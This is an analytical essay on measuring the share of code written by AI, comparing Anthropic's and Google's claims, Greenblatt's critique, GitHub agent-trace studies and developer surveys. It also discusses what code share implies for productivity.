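That starting point is suspiciously low. At the end of 2024, AI wrote 29% of American Python functions on public GitHub, according to the *Science* study's estimate, and about 27% of new code at Google. Anthropic's engineers had access to Claude and are unlikely to have used AI only a tenth as much as the average GitHub user. The records probably missed most of the AI code they used. Anthropic says its staff in those years copied short pieces of code from a chatbot into their editors, which leaves little trace, and code from other companies' tools wouldn't have counted as Claude's. Some of the rise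 since then therefore probably comes from better record-keeping.

Anthropic's 80% is 51 points above the *Science* study's 29%. Anthropic's starting point is uncertain, but its growth after the study's data ended in 2024 exceeds that gap either way. Its share grew by 77 points if it started at 3%, or by 53 if it started at 27%, like Google.

### "Absolutely true", then "on many teams"

In September 2025, six months after the forecast, Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude". He added that people had thought his prediction was wrong because Anthropic hadn't fired 90% of its engineers. That addresses an objection about jobs, but the forecast was about code. At 70%, the low end of his range, Claude's share would have been 20 points below the forecast.

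In October, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it works with. Benioff asked whether the model was now writing 90% of all code at Anthropic. Amodei replied that it was doing so "on many teams" but "not uniformly".

The reply changes the claim substantially. If the teams where AI writes 90% of the code produce a quarter of the company's merged code, and AI writes 37% of everyone else's, then AI's share for the whole company is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 37%, or about 50%. The phrase "many teams" could describe such a company, and so could the news reports that Claude wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, if readers didn't ask which teams the reports meant.

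### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt concluded that Claude was not writing 90% of Anthropic's code in October 2025, at least as most people would understand the phrase. He gave three estimates:

- Across the whole company, AI wrote about 50% of the lines of merged code.
- On a minority of teams, it wrote around 90% of them.
- If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts that someone ran once, the company's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

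The evidence behind these numbers is thin. Greenblatt had Amodei's public statements, private conversations with Anthropic employees, and a claim of 90% that another employee made at a conference. He came to believe the 90% claim was false. He had no logs or internal data, and nobody outside the private conversations can check what the employees said or how they knew it.

Anthropic's later figures support him on the main point. In May 2026, after seven more months of growing use, the company measured Claude's share of merged lines at "more than 80%". If the share had already been 90% in October, either it failed to grow over those months or the measurement missed much of Claude's code. An average of 50% in October fits much better, as it implies growth of about 30 points in seven months, roughly the pace Google reported over the same winter. But 60% or 65% would fit too, so the later figures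 support "much less than 90%" more firmly than 50%.

Greenblatt criticized Amodei, not the journalists who repeated the 90%. In his view, Amodei made a false statement and took it back a moment later without making the correction clear. He thought Amodei had reasons to leave the first impression uncorrected, because it made his forecast look right and AI progress look faster. Greenblatt advised readers not to put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements, even about simple facts. He asked Anthropic to publish a figure in a more formal document, such as a system card (the technical report released with a new model), and to explain exactly what it had measured.

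Greenblatt also gave Amodei some credit. A careful reader of the whole exchange with Benioff could come away with roughly the right idea, and people who quote the March forecast often drop the "may" from its second half. Greenblatt said he was glad that Amodei made specific predictions at all, and worried that criticism like his own would discourage company leaders from making more.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered him directly. In the comments below his article, a reader reported that an Anthropic employee thought 90% "wasn't crazy" and said something to the effect that most of the work was in the remaining 10%. This remark is second-hand and doesn't define the 90% figure. The closest thing to an official answer was a footnote eight months later.

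### Merged code and all useful code

Greenblatt's 50% and his "closer to 90%" describe the same engineers in the same month. The higher figure also counts useful code that is never merged, such as a script an engineer runs once to chart the results of a failed experiment and then deletes.

AI probably writes nearly all such scripts, because they are short, nobody has to maintain them and mistakes in them do little harm. How much they raise the overall AI share depends on how many there are. The table shows how many lines of unmerged code per merged line would bring that share to 90%.

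| AI share of merged code | If AI writes all the unmerged code | If AI writes 95% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, Greenblatt's estimate for October 2025 | 4 lines | 8 lines |
| 80%, the minimum Anthropic measured in May 2026 | 1 line | 2 lines |

Four lines of throwaway code per merged line is a lot, though perhaps not for a company whose staff spend their days running experiments. Two-thirds of a line of throwaway code per merged line would be enough to reach 70%, the midpoint between 50% and 90%. Anthropic hasn't published the real ratio, which would be hard to measure. Greenblatt asks, for instance, whether to include the one-line commands an agent types to list files or start a test.

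An AI company also has to decide whether to count code that its models write during training. In reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score, a model may write huge numbers of programs that no employee reads. Counting them could push the AI-written share close to 100% without any change in how the engineers work. Greenblatt excludes these programs, along with synthetic data, which is AI-made material for training other models.

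He counts the sort of code that employees sometimes write or might otherwise have written. If Claude builds a web page for browsing experiment results, the page counts even if nobody would have bothered to make it by hand, because building such pages is a normal task for an engineer.

### The range given in January 2026

In January 2026, when Anthropic introduced a way for customers to measure their own use of Claude Code, it wrote that "across teams, 70–90% of code is now being written with Claude Code assistance". Amodei had mentioned the same limits in September, but he made a different claim. "Across teams" suggests that teams varied between 70% and 90%, so the average would be somewhere in between. "Written with Claude Code assistance" is also a weaker claim than "written by Claude".

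If Greenblatt was right about October, the average then rose by at least 20 percentage points in about three months. That is fast but possible, since Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November. The January figure may also come from a looser count, since Anthropic didn't say whether it used the customer tool to calculate it.

In the same announcement, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging 67% more pull requests per day as they used Claude Code more. That rise alone is too small to explain the share. If engineers had kept merging as many pull requests written by hand as before and Claude had written only the extra ones, Claude would have accounted for 67 of every 167, or 40%. To reach 70%, Claude must also have taken over code that engineers used to write themselves, unless its pull requests were much longer than theirs.

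### The footnote to the 80%

*When AI builds itself*, the article of June 2026, has the most precise definition Anthropic has given. In a footnote to the "more than 80%", Anthropic explains that its leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, "including scripts and experimental code", while the 80% is the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. ("Production" is the software that a company actually runs or releases.)

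The two figures therefore differ in what they cover, the distinction Greenblatt had drawn in October, and in method. The 90% is an estimate by executives, while the 80% comes from what Anthropic calls an attribution pipeline, software that traces merged lines back to Claude. The footnote contains no retraction of Amodei's "absolutely true" from the previous autumn, when the 90% was presented as a share of the company's code with no mention of scripts.

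Anthropic calls the 80% figure conservative for two reasons. Gaps in the pipeline mean that some lines Claude wrote are not attributed to it. The unattributed lines also include automatically generated code, which lowers Claude's share even though no person wrote it.

For example, suppose Claude wrote 87 of 100 merged lines, a conventional code generator produced 6, and engineers typed 7. The pipeline correctly attributes 82 lines to Claude but misses the other 5 it wrote.

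| Count | Calculation | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| As the pipeline measures it | 82 of 100 | 82% |
| With the missed lines added | 87 of 100 | 87% |
| With the generated lines also left out | 87 of 94 | 93% |

In this example, Claude wrote more than 90% of the merged code that either Claude or a person wrote, without counting any scripts. So the gap between Anthropic's two figures could come from the scripts, the limits of the measurement, or both. The second reason also shows that Anthropic's internal count differs from the line matching it offers customers, which excludes generated files.

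Some evidence supports the claim that 80% is too low. In the same article, Anthropic says its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude's share had been exactly 80%, the remaining 20% would have been 1.6 times as much code as an engineer merged in 2024. People who now spend much of their time directing and reviewing Claude are unlikely to be writing 60% more code by hand than before. Either Claude's share was well above 80%, or many of the remaining lines were generated automatically or written by Claude but not counted as its work.

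The pipeline may also credit Claude with some lines that people wrote, a possibility Anthropic doesn't mention in the footnote. But such errors would have to be large to cancel out the two gaps it does mention.

News outlets reported different figures. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, uses the measured share but omits "more than". The Decoder covered the same article under the headline *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, presumably using the leaders' estimate. The two figures describe different bodies of code, but readers couldn't tell that from the headlines.

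Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing a week before its article came out, and that some observers wondered whether the article was partly meant to generate excitement. If so, it is odd that Anthropic put the lower of its two figures in the main text and the higher one in a footnote, though an 80% share with a definition may be more persuasive to investors than a vaguer 90%.

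### Leading 26% of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure that looks far lower. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report on KSL, says Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research work in August and was fully autonomous in none of it. The scale used to rate Claude's role comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI.

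These figures measure shares of work, not of code. If a researcher plans an experiment in detail and Claude writes all 2,000 lines of the program for it, Claude's share of the code is 100%, but the researcher led the task. Now suppose a researcher tells Claude only that a training run keeps crashing, and Claude decides what to test, finds the cause and fixes it by changing one line. Claude would have led two days' worth of work but added almost nothing to its share of the code.

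Claude led about 1% of Anthropic's research and development work in March 2026, and by May it was writing more than 80% of the company's merged code. The two figures differ so much because engineers had handed over most of the code writing while people still led nearly all of the work.

Two of the percentages are easy to confuse with other figures, but the similarities are coincidental. The 26% is close to the *Science* study's 29%, and the 90% for collaboration resembles the "more than 90%" that Anthropic's leaders had been giving for code. The collaboration figure is the less demanding measure, since a task can qualify without Claude having written most of its code, or any of it.

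### More than 90% in September 2026

Anthropic's latest figure comes from the documents for its stock market listing. In late October, LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported on the first public version, known as an S-1. An amended version states that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code base in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). The publisher labels this short brief as AI-generated, so its exact wording should be treated with some caution, but Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) also gives 90%.

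"Contributions to the code base" suggests merged code, excluding throwaway scripts. If the company counted lines, as it did in May, the AI-written share of merged code had risen by up to ten points in four months, reaching the level its leaders had claimed for the broader measure that includes those scripts. If it counted pull requests or commits, the two figures aren't comparable.

The table puts the figures for merged code next to the broader or less clearly defined ones.

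| Period | Merged code | Broader or undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | None given |
| September–October 2025 | About 50% (Greenblatt) | "70, 80, 90%" (Amodei) |
| January 2026 | None given | 70–90% "with Claude Code assistance" |
| May 2026 | More than 80% | 90% or more |
| September 2026 | More than 90%, if "contributions" means merged lines | None given |

In autumn 2025, Anthropic's share of AI-written code could vary by as much as 40 points depending on the definition. By May 2026 the difference was about ten points. The definition matters less as AI comes to write nearly all the code, because less code counts as AI-written under one definition but not another. The share under the broader definition barely changed over the same year, so anyone who followed only Amodei's statements would have missed most of the growth.

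Amodei's forecast came true late, at least for Anthropic. If the September figure counts lines, Claude's measured share of merged code passed 90% between May and September 2026. That is 14 to 18 months after the forecast, and Amodei had predicted three to six. In October 2025 Greenblatt had expected it to take 9 to 15 months, which was either slightly too optimistic or about right, depending on how many of Claude's lines the pipeline was missing in May.

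Even the 90% may be too low. 金融界 also reports that in the third quarter each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average. The 10% not attributed to Claude would still be four and a half times what an engineer produced in 2024. If engineers were writing as much by hand as they did then, and they were probably writing less, their share would be about 2%. The rest of the unattributed code would be generated files and code by Claude that the records had missed.

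A listing document is a better source than a remark on stage because misleading investors carries legal risk, but it doesn't replace an outside check. In September Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and have them monitor figures such as the 26%. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the nonprofit METR has already spent about 11 weeks examining some of the company's internal data and interviewing staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that help from AI was much of the reason. Its estimate measures speed, so it can't confirm what share of the code Claude wrote.

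## Code outside the AI companies since 2024

Anthropic and Google build the coding tools that their own engineers use, so their figures may not describe other programmers. The *Science* study by Daniotti and colleagues covers other programmers, but its data end in December 2024, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of its classifier on code from 2025 or 2026. Later evidence comes from traces that coding agents leave in public repositories and from surveys in which developers estimate how much of their code AI writes.

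### How researchers find agent traces

For their study of GitHub projects, Robbes and colleagues compiled 196 patterns for detecting 63 coding agents and similar tools. They looked for co-author lines, branch names, files with an agent's instructions or settings, agents named as a commit's main author, and labels on pull requests. They also read each project's `.gitignore`, which lists files that Git should keep out of the repository. If the list includes an agent's settings file, someone on the project has probably used the agent, even though outsiders can't see the file.

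A trace is good evidence that someone used an agent. The researchers checked about 400 flagged commits by hand and found that only 2% had clearly been flagged by mistake. Among about 400 pull requests, they found one mistake.

The absence of a trace proves much less, because autocomplete and pasted chat output leave none in commits, and neither does an agent if the programmer commits its edits by hand. Users can also switch the marks off in the settings, and some go further. Robbes and colleagues found projects with long instructions telling Claude Code not to sign its commits, and one automated method for removing the labels that Codex, OpenAI's agent, adds to pull requests.

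Agents also leave traces in different places. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) compared its count of agents' commits with AIDev, a collection of pull requests opened by agents up to July 2025.

| Agent | Commits found by autumn 2025 | Pull requests in AIDev |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 850,157 | 5,137 |
| Codex | 843 | 814,522 |
| Cursor | 0 | 32,941 |

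Codex and Cursor often work through pull requests. Many projects "squash" a pull request when they merge it, combining its commits into one, which can erase the agent's mark. Hardly anyone would appear to use Codex in a count of commits alone, or Claude Code in a count of pull requests alone.

Even for a single agent, the number of commits found depends on the search method. Khosravani and Mockus found only 28,154 of Claude Code's commits by searching for its account as the author. They found the rest by searching the text of commit messages, which raised the total thirtyfold.

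Traces can also lead to overcounting. If an agent opened a pull request, Robbes and colleagues counted every commit in it by the same author as AI-assisted, although a person may have made some of them. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) examined pull requests in which agents fixed earlier work. Agents made all the commits in 76% of these pull requests and an average of 87% of the commits in each. The error from pull requests that mix agent and human commits is probably much smaller than the number of unmarked commits.

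### Agents in 22% of GitHub projects

In February 2026, Robbes and colleagues applied their patterns to 128,018 projects. Each had at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and 10 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow. These minimums exclude most coursework and small experiments, which the *Science* study could include.

The researchers found 15,467 projects with agent files or a mention of them in `.gitignore`. Another 12,951 had no such files but had commits with agent traces. Together, these projects make up 22.20% of the sample.

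The upper estimate of 28.66% includes projects in which nobody found a trace of an agent. Of the projects with agent files, only 61% also had marked commits. The researchers assumed that marked commits also reveal only 61% of the agent users among projects without agent files. Dividing the 12,951 projects that had marked commits but no agent files by 0.61 gives about 21,220, and adding the 15,467 projects with files gives 28.66% of the sample. Robbes and colleagues call this a very rough approximation, since nobody can observe the projects it adds.

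Both percentages are shares of projects, not of code, although 28.66% is close to the Science study's 29%. A project can qualify because it contains a file of instructions for an agent, even if the agent wrote none of its code. Among projects with marked commits, the median share was 6.7% of the commits made since the project adopted an agent, counting only projects with at least ten such commits. Only about 17% of all the projects had any marked commits, so marked commits were probably no more than a few percent of all commits.

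The project count is more useful for showing how quickly agents spread. In October 2025, Robbes and colleagues estimated adoption at 15% to 19%. Adoption sped up sharply at the start of 2026, after the release of models that worked better as agents.

### From 1.6% to 6.7% of commits

Khosravani and Mockus searched a much larger collection, the research archive World of Code, which covers more than 180 million repositories on GitHub and other sites. They found that commits attributed to AI rose from 1.6% of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026.

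Those percentages don't cover all 180 million repositories. They cover the 315,426 projects in which the researchers found at least one AI-attributed commit between December 2025 and April 2026. The other projects had none that the researchers could detect, so including them would lower the percentages. (The 6.7% also happens to match the median in the study of 128,018 projects, but that figure describes the typical adopter, and this one pools the commits of many projects.)

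The census also missed many of the agents' commits. Its commit searches detected almost nothing from Codex or Cursor. Its breakdown by agent for these months omits Copilot's agent, which had been the largest the previous autumn, so the 6.7% may omit it too. Even Claude Code's total looks low, since the census had 850,157 of its commits by autumn 2025, while a search of GitHub that October returned about 2.7 million. GitHub's search totals are approximate and may include copies of the same commit, but the difference is large.

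A census that relies on commits probably misses more Codex use than it once did. JetBrains Research (2026), part of a company that makes code editors, found that 3% of developers used Codex at work in January 2026 and 16% did by May–July. Such a census could therefore show slow growth in AI use while many programmers are moving to Codex.

### Why 6.7% can follow 29%

A reader who put the two percentages on one graph would see AI's share of public code fall by more than three-quarters in fifteen months. But they measure different things:

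| | The 29% | The 6.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Date | End of 2024 | March 2026 |
| Unit | New or largely rewritten functions | Commits |
| What counts as AI | Code that a classifier judges to be AI-written | Commits with an agent's mark |
| Code covered | Public Python code by US developers | 315,426 public projects, in any language |

The third row matters most because most of the AI-written code behind the 29% came from autocomplete and chat, which leave no trace. Khosravani and Mockus found no sign of Claude Code, Codex or Cursor's agent in a copy of the archive from December 2024. Early versions of the study by Robbes and colleagues also covered 2024 and found that very few projects used agents. A count of agent traces at the end of 2024 would have given a figure near zero for the same code that the classifier put at 29% AI-written.

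AI's share also depends on whether one counts commits or lines, because agents' commits are larger. In projects with both kinds of commit, Robbes and colleagues found that the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines and the median human one 11. Suppose a project has 100 commits of these sizes and 7 of them are marked as an agent's. The marked commits add 217 of the project's 1,240 new lines, or 17.5%. If AI also wrote a quarter of the lines in the unmarked commits, its share of the new lines would be 38%.

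So if 6.7% of commits are marked, the AI share of code could still be well above 29% or below it, because nobody knows how much AI code the unmarked commits contain. The census is better evidence of a trend than of the overall share. The marked share of commits quadrupled in three months, although part of that increase could come from people switching to agents that leave marks.

### What developers report

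Three large surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked developers what percentage of their code involved AI. Their answers can include AI use that leaves no trace.

| Survey | Who answered | Period | What counted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) | 979 people who had used AI at work | 2025 | Code "generated or significantly assisted" by AI | 42% |
| JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) | More than 15,000 professional developers | The previous month, asked in May–July 2026 | Code fully generated by agents | 47% |
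| DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) | Developers at more than 500 companies | April–June 2026 | Code generated by AI and merged without major human rewriting | 52% |

The definitions behind the averages differ too much for the rise from 42% to 52% to be evidence of steady growth. Sonar's definition is the broadest, since it includes code that a person wrote with a lot of AI help. JetBrains asked about such code separately. Its respondents said that, on average, agents fully generated 47% of their code, while they wrote 38% with some AI assistance and 27% with none.

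Those three numbers add up to 112% because people chose ranges such as 21%–40% and JetBrains used the middle of each range. Scaled to total 100%, they become about 42% for agents, 34% for assisted code and 24% for code written without AI, so AI had some part in about 76% of the code. This is the closest JetBrains equivalent of Sonar's 42%, though "some" assistance includes more code than "significant" assistance. AI's share therefore probably rose by much more between the two surveys than the 5 points between their headline figures.

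In October 2025, Sonar also asked its question about earlier years. Respondents put the share at 6% for 2023 and 19% for 2024. If growth was steady between the middle of 2024 and the middle of 2025, the share at the end of 2024 was about 30%, almost the same as the *Science* study's 29%. The match is encouraging, but it depends on people's memories of the previous year, and Sonar surveyed only people who had used AI at work.

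**DX** sells a platform for measuring software teams' productivity, and its customers include Dropbox and Pinterest. It has the largest multi-company data set of the three. An earlier round covered 121,000 developers at more than 450 companies, according to ShiftMag's *This CTO Says 93% of Developers Use AI*. DX puts the average share of AI-written code at 24% for the last quarter of 2025, 34% for the first quarter of 2026 and 52% for the second.

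These figures are developers' own estimates, not measurements from tool logs, although DX also collects a lot of data automatically. In its newsletter about the second-quarter results, *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), DX interprets them as the share of coding work that people delegate to AI, "rather than literal measures of code output". It assumes that people think about how often they ask AI to do something, not how many lines it produces. If AI writes longer code than people do, its share of lines could be higher than 52%.

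DX originally gave 27.4% for the first quarter of 2026, but a later chart gives 34%. The chart shows company averages, so different weighting might explain the change. But for the second quarter, DX gives 52% in the chart and 52.7% across all developers, which suggests that weighting makes little difference. The share rose by 18 or 25 points in a single quarter, depending on which first-quarter figure is right. Some of this very fast rise may reflect exaggeration. DX warns that developers may overstate their use of AI if they think it affects how their employer judges them.

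Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits if customers believe they have a lot of AI code to check. JetBrains sells AI coding tools as well as editors. DX sells a way to measure AI use, and its sample consists of companies that pay for such measurements, which may have adopted AI faster than most. JetBrains has the most representative sample of the three, because it set quotas by region and adjusted the results to avoid giving too much weight to people who already knew its products.

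Managers gave higher estimates in a survey for New Relic, which sells software-monitoring tools. EconoTimes reports that 67% of 200 American technology decision-makers put AI's share of their organisation's weekly code between 51% and 75%. Their estimates covered code that AI had "generated or significantly refactored", and they worked at larger companies that already used AI for programming. Managers also see less of the code than developers do, so the developers' surveys are better evidence.

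### Languages, countries and kinds of project

The *Science* study covered only Python, but that probably explains little of the gap between its figure and the companies' figures. In the survey by JetBrains Research, Python and Java developers said agents generated 48% to 51% of their code on average. Developers who mainly used Go, JavaScript or TypeScript said 54% to 55%. C and C++ developers used agents least and wrote 38% of their code without any AI. Even if Python had trailed Go, JavaScript and TypeScript by as much in public code in 2024, the difference would have been only a few points.

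Robbes and colleagues found even smaller differences between the main languages. Among projects with marked commits, Python, Java, JavaScript, C and C++ were all close to the overall median. The result for C and C++ seems to contradict the survey, but this comparison leaves out projects with no marked commits. C and C++ projects could be less likely to adopt agents and still use them about as much as other projects once they do.

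Differences between countries may have changed more. The *Science* study put China last of its six countries at the end of 2024, at 12%. In mid-2026, JetBrains found that 32% to 35% of developers in China, Japan and South Korea used agents for more than 80% of their code, twice the rate in Europe and the UK. China may have caught up as its own AI models improved, but the samples also differ. The *Science* study used code from GitHub, which many Chinese programmers don't use, while the JetBrains survey covers paid work.

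The pattern by experience may also have reversed. Daniotti and colleagues found the most AI code among the newest GitHub users. JetBrains found that senior developers were more likely than juniors to have agents write nearly all their code, while juniors tended to write code with AI's help. Time on GitHub is only a rough measure of experience, so the difference may not reflect a real change. But a reversal would make sense if delegating a whole task to an agent takes more skill than asking a chatbot for a function.

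Adoption varies more with the kind of project than with the programming language. Robbes and colleagues found agent files in 26% of the youngest tenth of projects and 8% of the oldest. Large projects were more likely than small ones to have such files, but usually had a smaller share of commits with agents' marks. Projects about AI agents had some of the highest adoption rates, while those about Linux or computer graphics were below average.

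The researchers also compared the public repositories of large organisations. The table shows how many contained agent files or mentioned them in `.gitignore` in February 2026.

| Organisation | Public repositories in the sample | With agent files |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, including GitHub | 938 | 25.8% |
| Nvidia | 107 | 15.9% |
| Meta | 108 | 14.8% |
| Amazon | 416 | 12.7% |
| Google | 629 | 9.9% |
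| HashiCorp | 132 | 2.3% |
| All projects in the study | 128,018 | 12.1% |

Google is below average, even though its chief executive had put AI's share of the company's new code at 50% a few months earlier. The 50% could still be right, because Google's engineers use internal tools that may not leave the usual files, and its public repositories could contain a very different mixture of work from its private ones. So Google's figure can't be checked by counting agent files in its public projects, and even within one company, public code may be a poor guide to private code.

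### Ordinary firms and the firms that build the tools

The table compares survey figures for ordinary firms with figures for Google and Anthropic from roughly the same dates. The Google and Anthropic figures come from earlier sections and include Greenblatt's outside estimate for Anthropic in October 2025.

| Group | End of 2024 | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developers, public Python functions | 29% | Not measured | Not measured |
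| DX's customers | None given | 24% | 52% |
| Google | About 27% | 50% | 75% |
| Anthropic | Uncertain | About 50% | More than 80% |

In spring 2026, DX's customers reported about the same share of AI-written code as Google had the previous autumn, which puts them roughly half a year behind. They were 23 points below Google in the same quarter, which is half of the original 46-point gap between Google and the *Science* study. Different dates can't explain this 23-point gap. Different definitions could explain part of it, since DX excludes code that people heavily rewrote and Google hasn't said how it treats such code.

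DX's 24% for late 2025 is five points below the *Science* study's 29%, although it was measured a year later. Ordinary firms may have used less AI than people writing public Python code. But the *Science* study counted only functions that were almost entirely new, while DX asked about all merged code, including small fixes to old programs. If AI was better at writing new functions than at making such fixes, the two methods could give different figures even for the same programmers.

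Companies that build AI tools are likely to be ahead because their engineers can use new models before customers get them, and can ask the people who make a tool to fix it when it fails. They also face fewer limits on spending. DX found that the median organisation spent about $1,500 on AI in the third quarter of 2025 and nearly $44,000 in the second quarter of 2026. Most of its customers were therefore spending very little on these tools when Google was already reporting 50%.

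Cost could also make agent use differ between ordinary firms and open-source projects. Agents make many calls to a language model for each task, so heavy use is expensive. An employer usually pays for a developer's tools at work, while a volunteer may have to pay for a subscription or accept the limits of a free one. For this reason, Robbes and colleagues think agent use is probably higher in industry than in open source. However, many people who write public code are employees, and some can use the same tools for their jobs and their public code.

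A reasonable guess is that AI wrote 40% to 50% of public US Python code in spring 2026. If the share had kept growing at the earlier pace in the *Science* study, it would have reached about 42%. Python developers in the JetBrains survey reported 48% to 51%, or about 43% to 46% after the same scaling as before. The share would probably be lower among volunteers with less access to paid tools, but the *Science* classifier would also count some of the code that JetBrains puts under "some AI assistance". If this guess is right, Google's 75% was 25 to 35 percentage points above the share for public Python code at the same date. Only a new study of public Python code could narrow the range.

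## What a share says about the work done

If AI writes 80% of a company's code, it would be doing 80% of the programmers' work only if every AI-written line replaced one that a person would otherwise have written, and AI-written and human-written lines represented the same amount of work. Programmers would also have to do nothing except write code, and spend no time directing or checking the AI.

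### The total can grow

Suppose a team wrote 100 lines a week before it had AI. It could reach an AI share of 80% in very different ways.

| | Human lines | AI lines | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| AI replaces most human code | 20 | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| AI replaces half of it and adds more | 50 | 200 | 250 | 80% |
| AI replaces none of it | 100 | 400 | 500 | 80% |

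In the last row, people write exactly as much as before. The share alone can't distinguish that case from the one in which they write a fifth as much, but the growth in total code can:

human code now ÷ human code before = (1 − AI share) × (total code now ÷ total code before)

For the last row, this gives 0.2 × 5 = 1. By the same formula, the amount of hand-written code would not have fallen at Google's 75% if the company's total had quadrupled, and at 29% a rise of only 41% would be enough.

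A commenter on *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* explained why the total amount of code tends to grow. If a tool is good at producing one kind of code, such as automated tests, people will ask for more of that kind. It could then make up 90% of new code while replacing little of what people used to write.

Code volume is also growing across GitHub as a whole. According to Anthropic, GitHub received roughly one billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the 2025 weekly average.

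### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic has published both numbers needed for the formula. It reported eight times as much merged code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and a Claude share of more than 80%. With a share of 80%, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the 2024 total per engineer (0.2 × 8). Taken at face value, this means engineers were writing more code by hand than in 2024, and all of Claude's code was additional.

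The 1.6 is an upper bound, because the remainder also contains generated files and untraced Claude code. The periods don't match exactly either, since the share is for May and the growth is for the quarter, while the introduction to Anthropic's article compares today's output with 2021–2025 instead of 2024. Who counts as an engineer is also somewhat unclear. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, notes that Anthropic's chart divides by everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, which would include a salesperson who had just started using Claude to program.

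Repeating the calculation for other periods makes the face-value reading look even less likely. The growth for late 2025 comes from Kwa, and the figures for the third quarter of 2026 come from the Chinese report on Anthropic's listing documents.

| Period | Code per engineer (2024 = 1) | Claude's share | Remainder (2024 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | About 50% (Greenblatt's estimate) | 1.25 |
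| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | More than 80% | Up to 1.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | More than 45 | More than 90% | About 4.5 |

The remainder is a poor measure of how much code people still write, because engineers can't plausibly have been writing more and more by hand while handing their work to Claude. One employee Anthropic quotes hadn't written any code for about five months.

Even if engineers had stopped writing code altogether by the second quarter, Claude could have replaced only the one unit that each of them merged in 2024. Claude wrote at least 6.4 units per engineer, so at least 5.4 of those, or 84%, were additional code.

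### Lines, effort and the rest of the job

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's trial of AI tools in early 2025, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, according to Kwa, who uses a rough central value of 1.83. If Claude needs 1.83 lines where a person needs one, 80 AI lines do the work of about 44 human ones. An AI share of 80% by lines is then about 69% when measured by what the code does, and the additional part of Claude's code at Anthropic falls from 84% to 71%. The estimate comes from ten developers using older models, so it only roughly indicates the size of the effect. The *Science* figure avoids this problem because it counts functions, whatever their length.

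Some code is also much harder to write. Another comment on Greenblatt's article gives the hypothetical example of nine simple web apps that AI wrote in full and one library of valuable algorithms that people wrote mostly by hand. If all ten were the same length, AI would have written about 90% of the code, but the library might have taken most of the effort.

People also do work on AI-written code. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). They said they used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of it. They spent much of the remaining time guiding Claude and checking the results.

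Programmers also do work other than coding. In a note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) imagines an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day. AI then halves the time a pull request takes, so the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests. METR values the day's work as the square root of documents × pull requests, which assumes that each is worth more when there is more of the other. The value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.7, a 41% increase. Even if AI wrote all the code in those pull requests, a share of 100%, the engineer would be only 41% more productive.

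Kwa applies the same kind of formula to Anthropic. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and now produce eight times as much code but no more of anything else, their research output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. Allowing for wordier code and smaller gains on the most important code brings this down to about two. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with it. The result depends heavily on how much time researchers used to spend coding. If it was 30% instead of half, the same formula gives 1.9.

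### What happened to output in the *Science* study

If AI did 29% of the work and people worked as much as before, output would rise by 41% (1 ÷ 0.71 = 1.41). Daniotti and colleagues found that going from no AI use to 29% was associated with only 3.6% more commits per quarter. The increase was 6.2% for senior developers, and there was no statistically significant gain for early-career developers.

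The researchers compared each developer with the same developer at other times. Suppose a programmer makes 100 commits in a quarter without AI and 108 in a later quarter with it. If developers in general made 4% more commits in the later quarter, the comparison links only the other 4% or so to AI. This method removes lasting differences between people, such as the possibility that keen programmers both commit more and use more AI, but not changes in a person's work. Someone who starts a new project may commit more and also ask AI for more functions, which would make AI look more helpful than it was.

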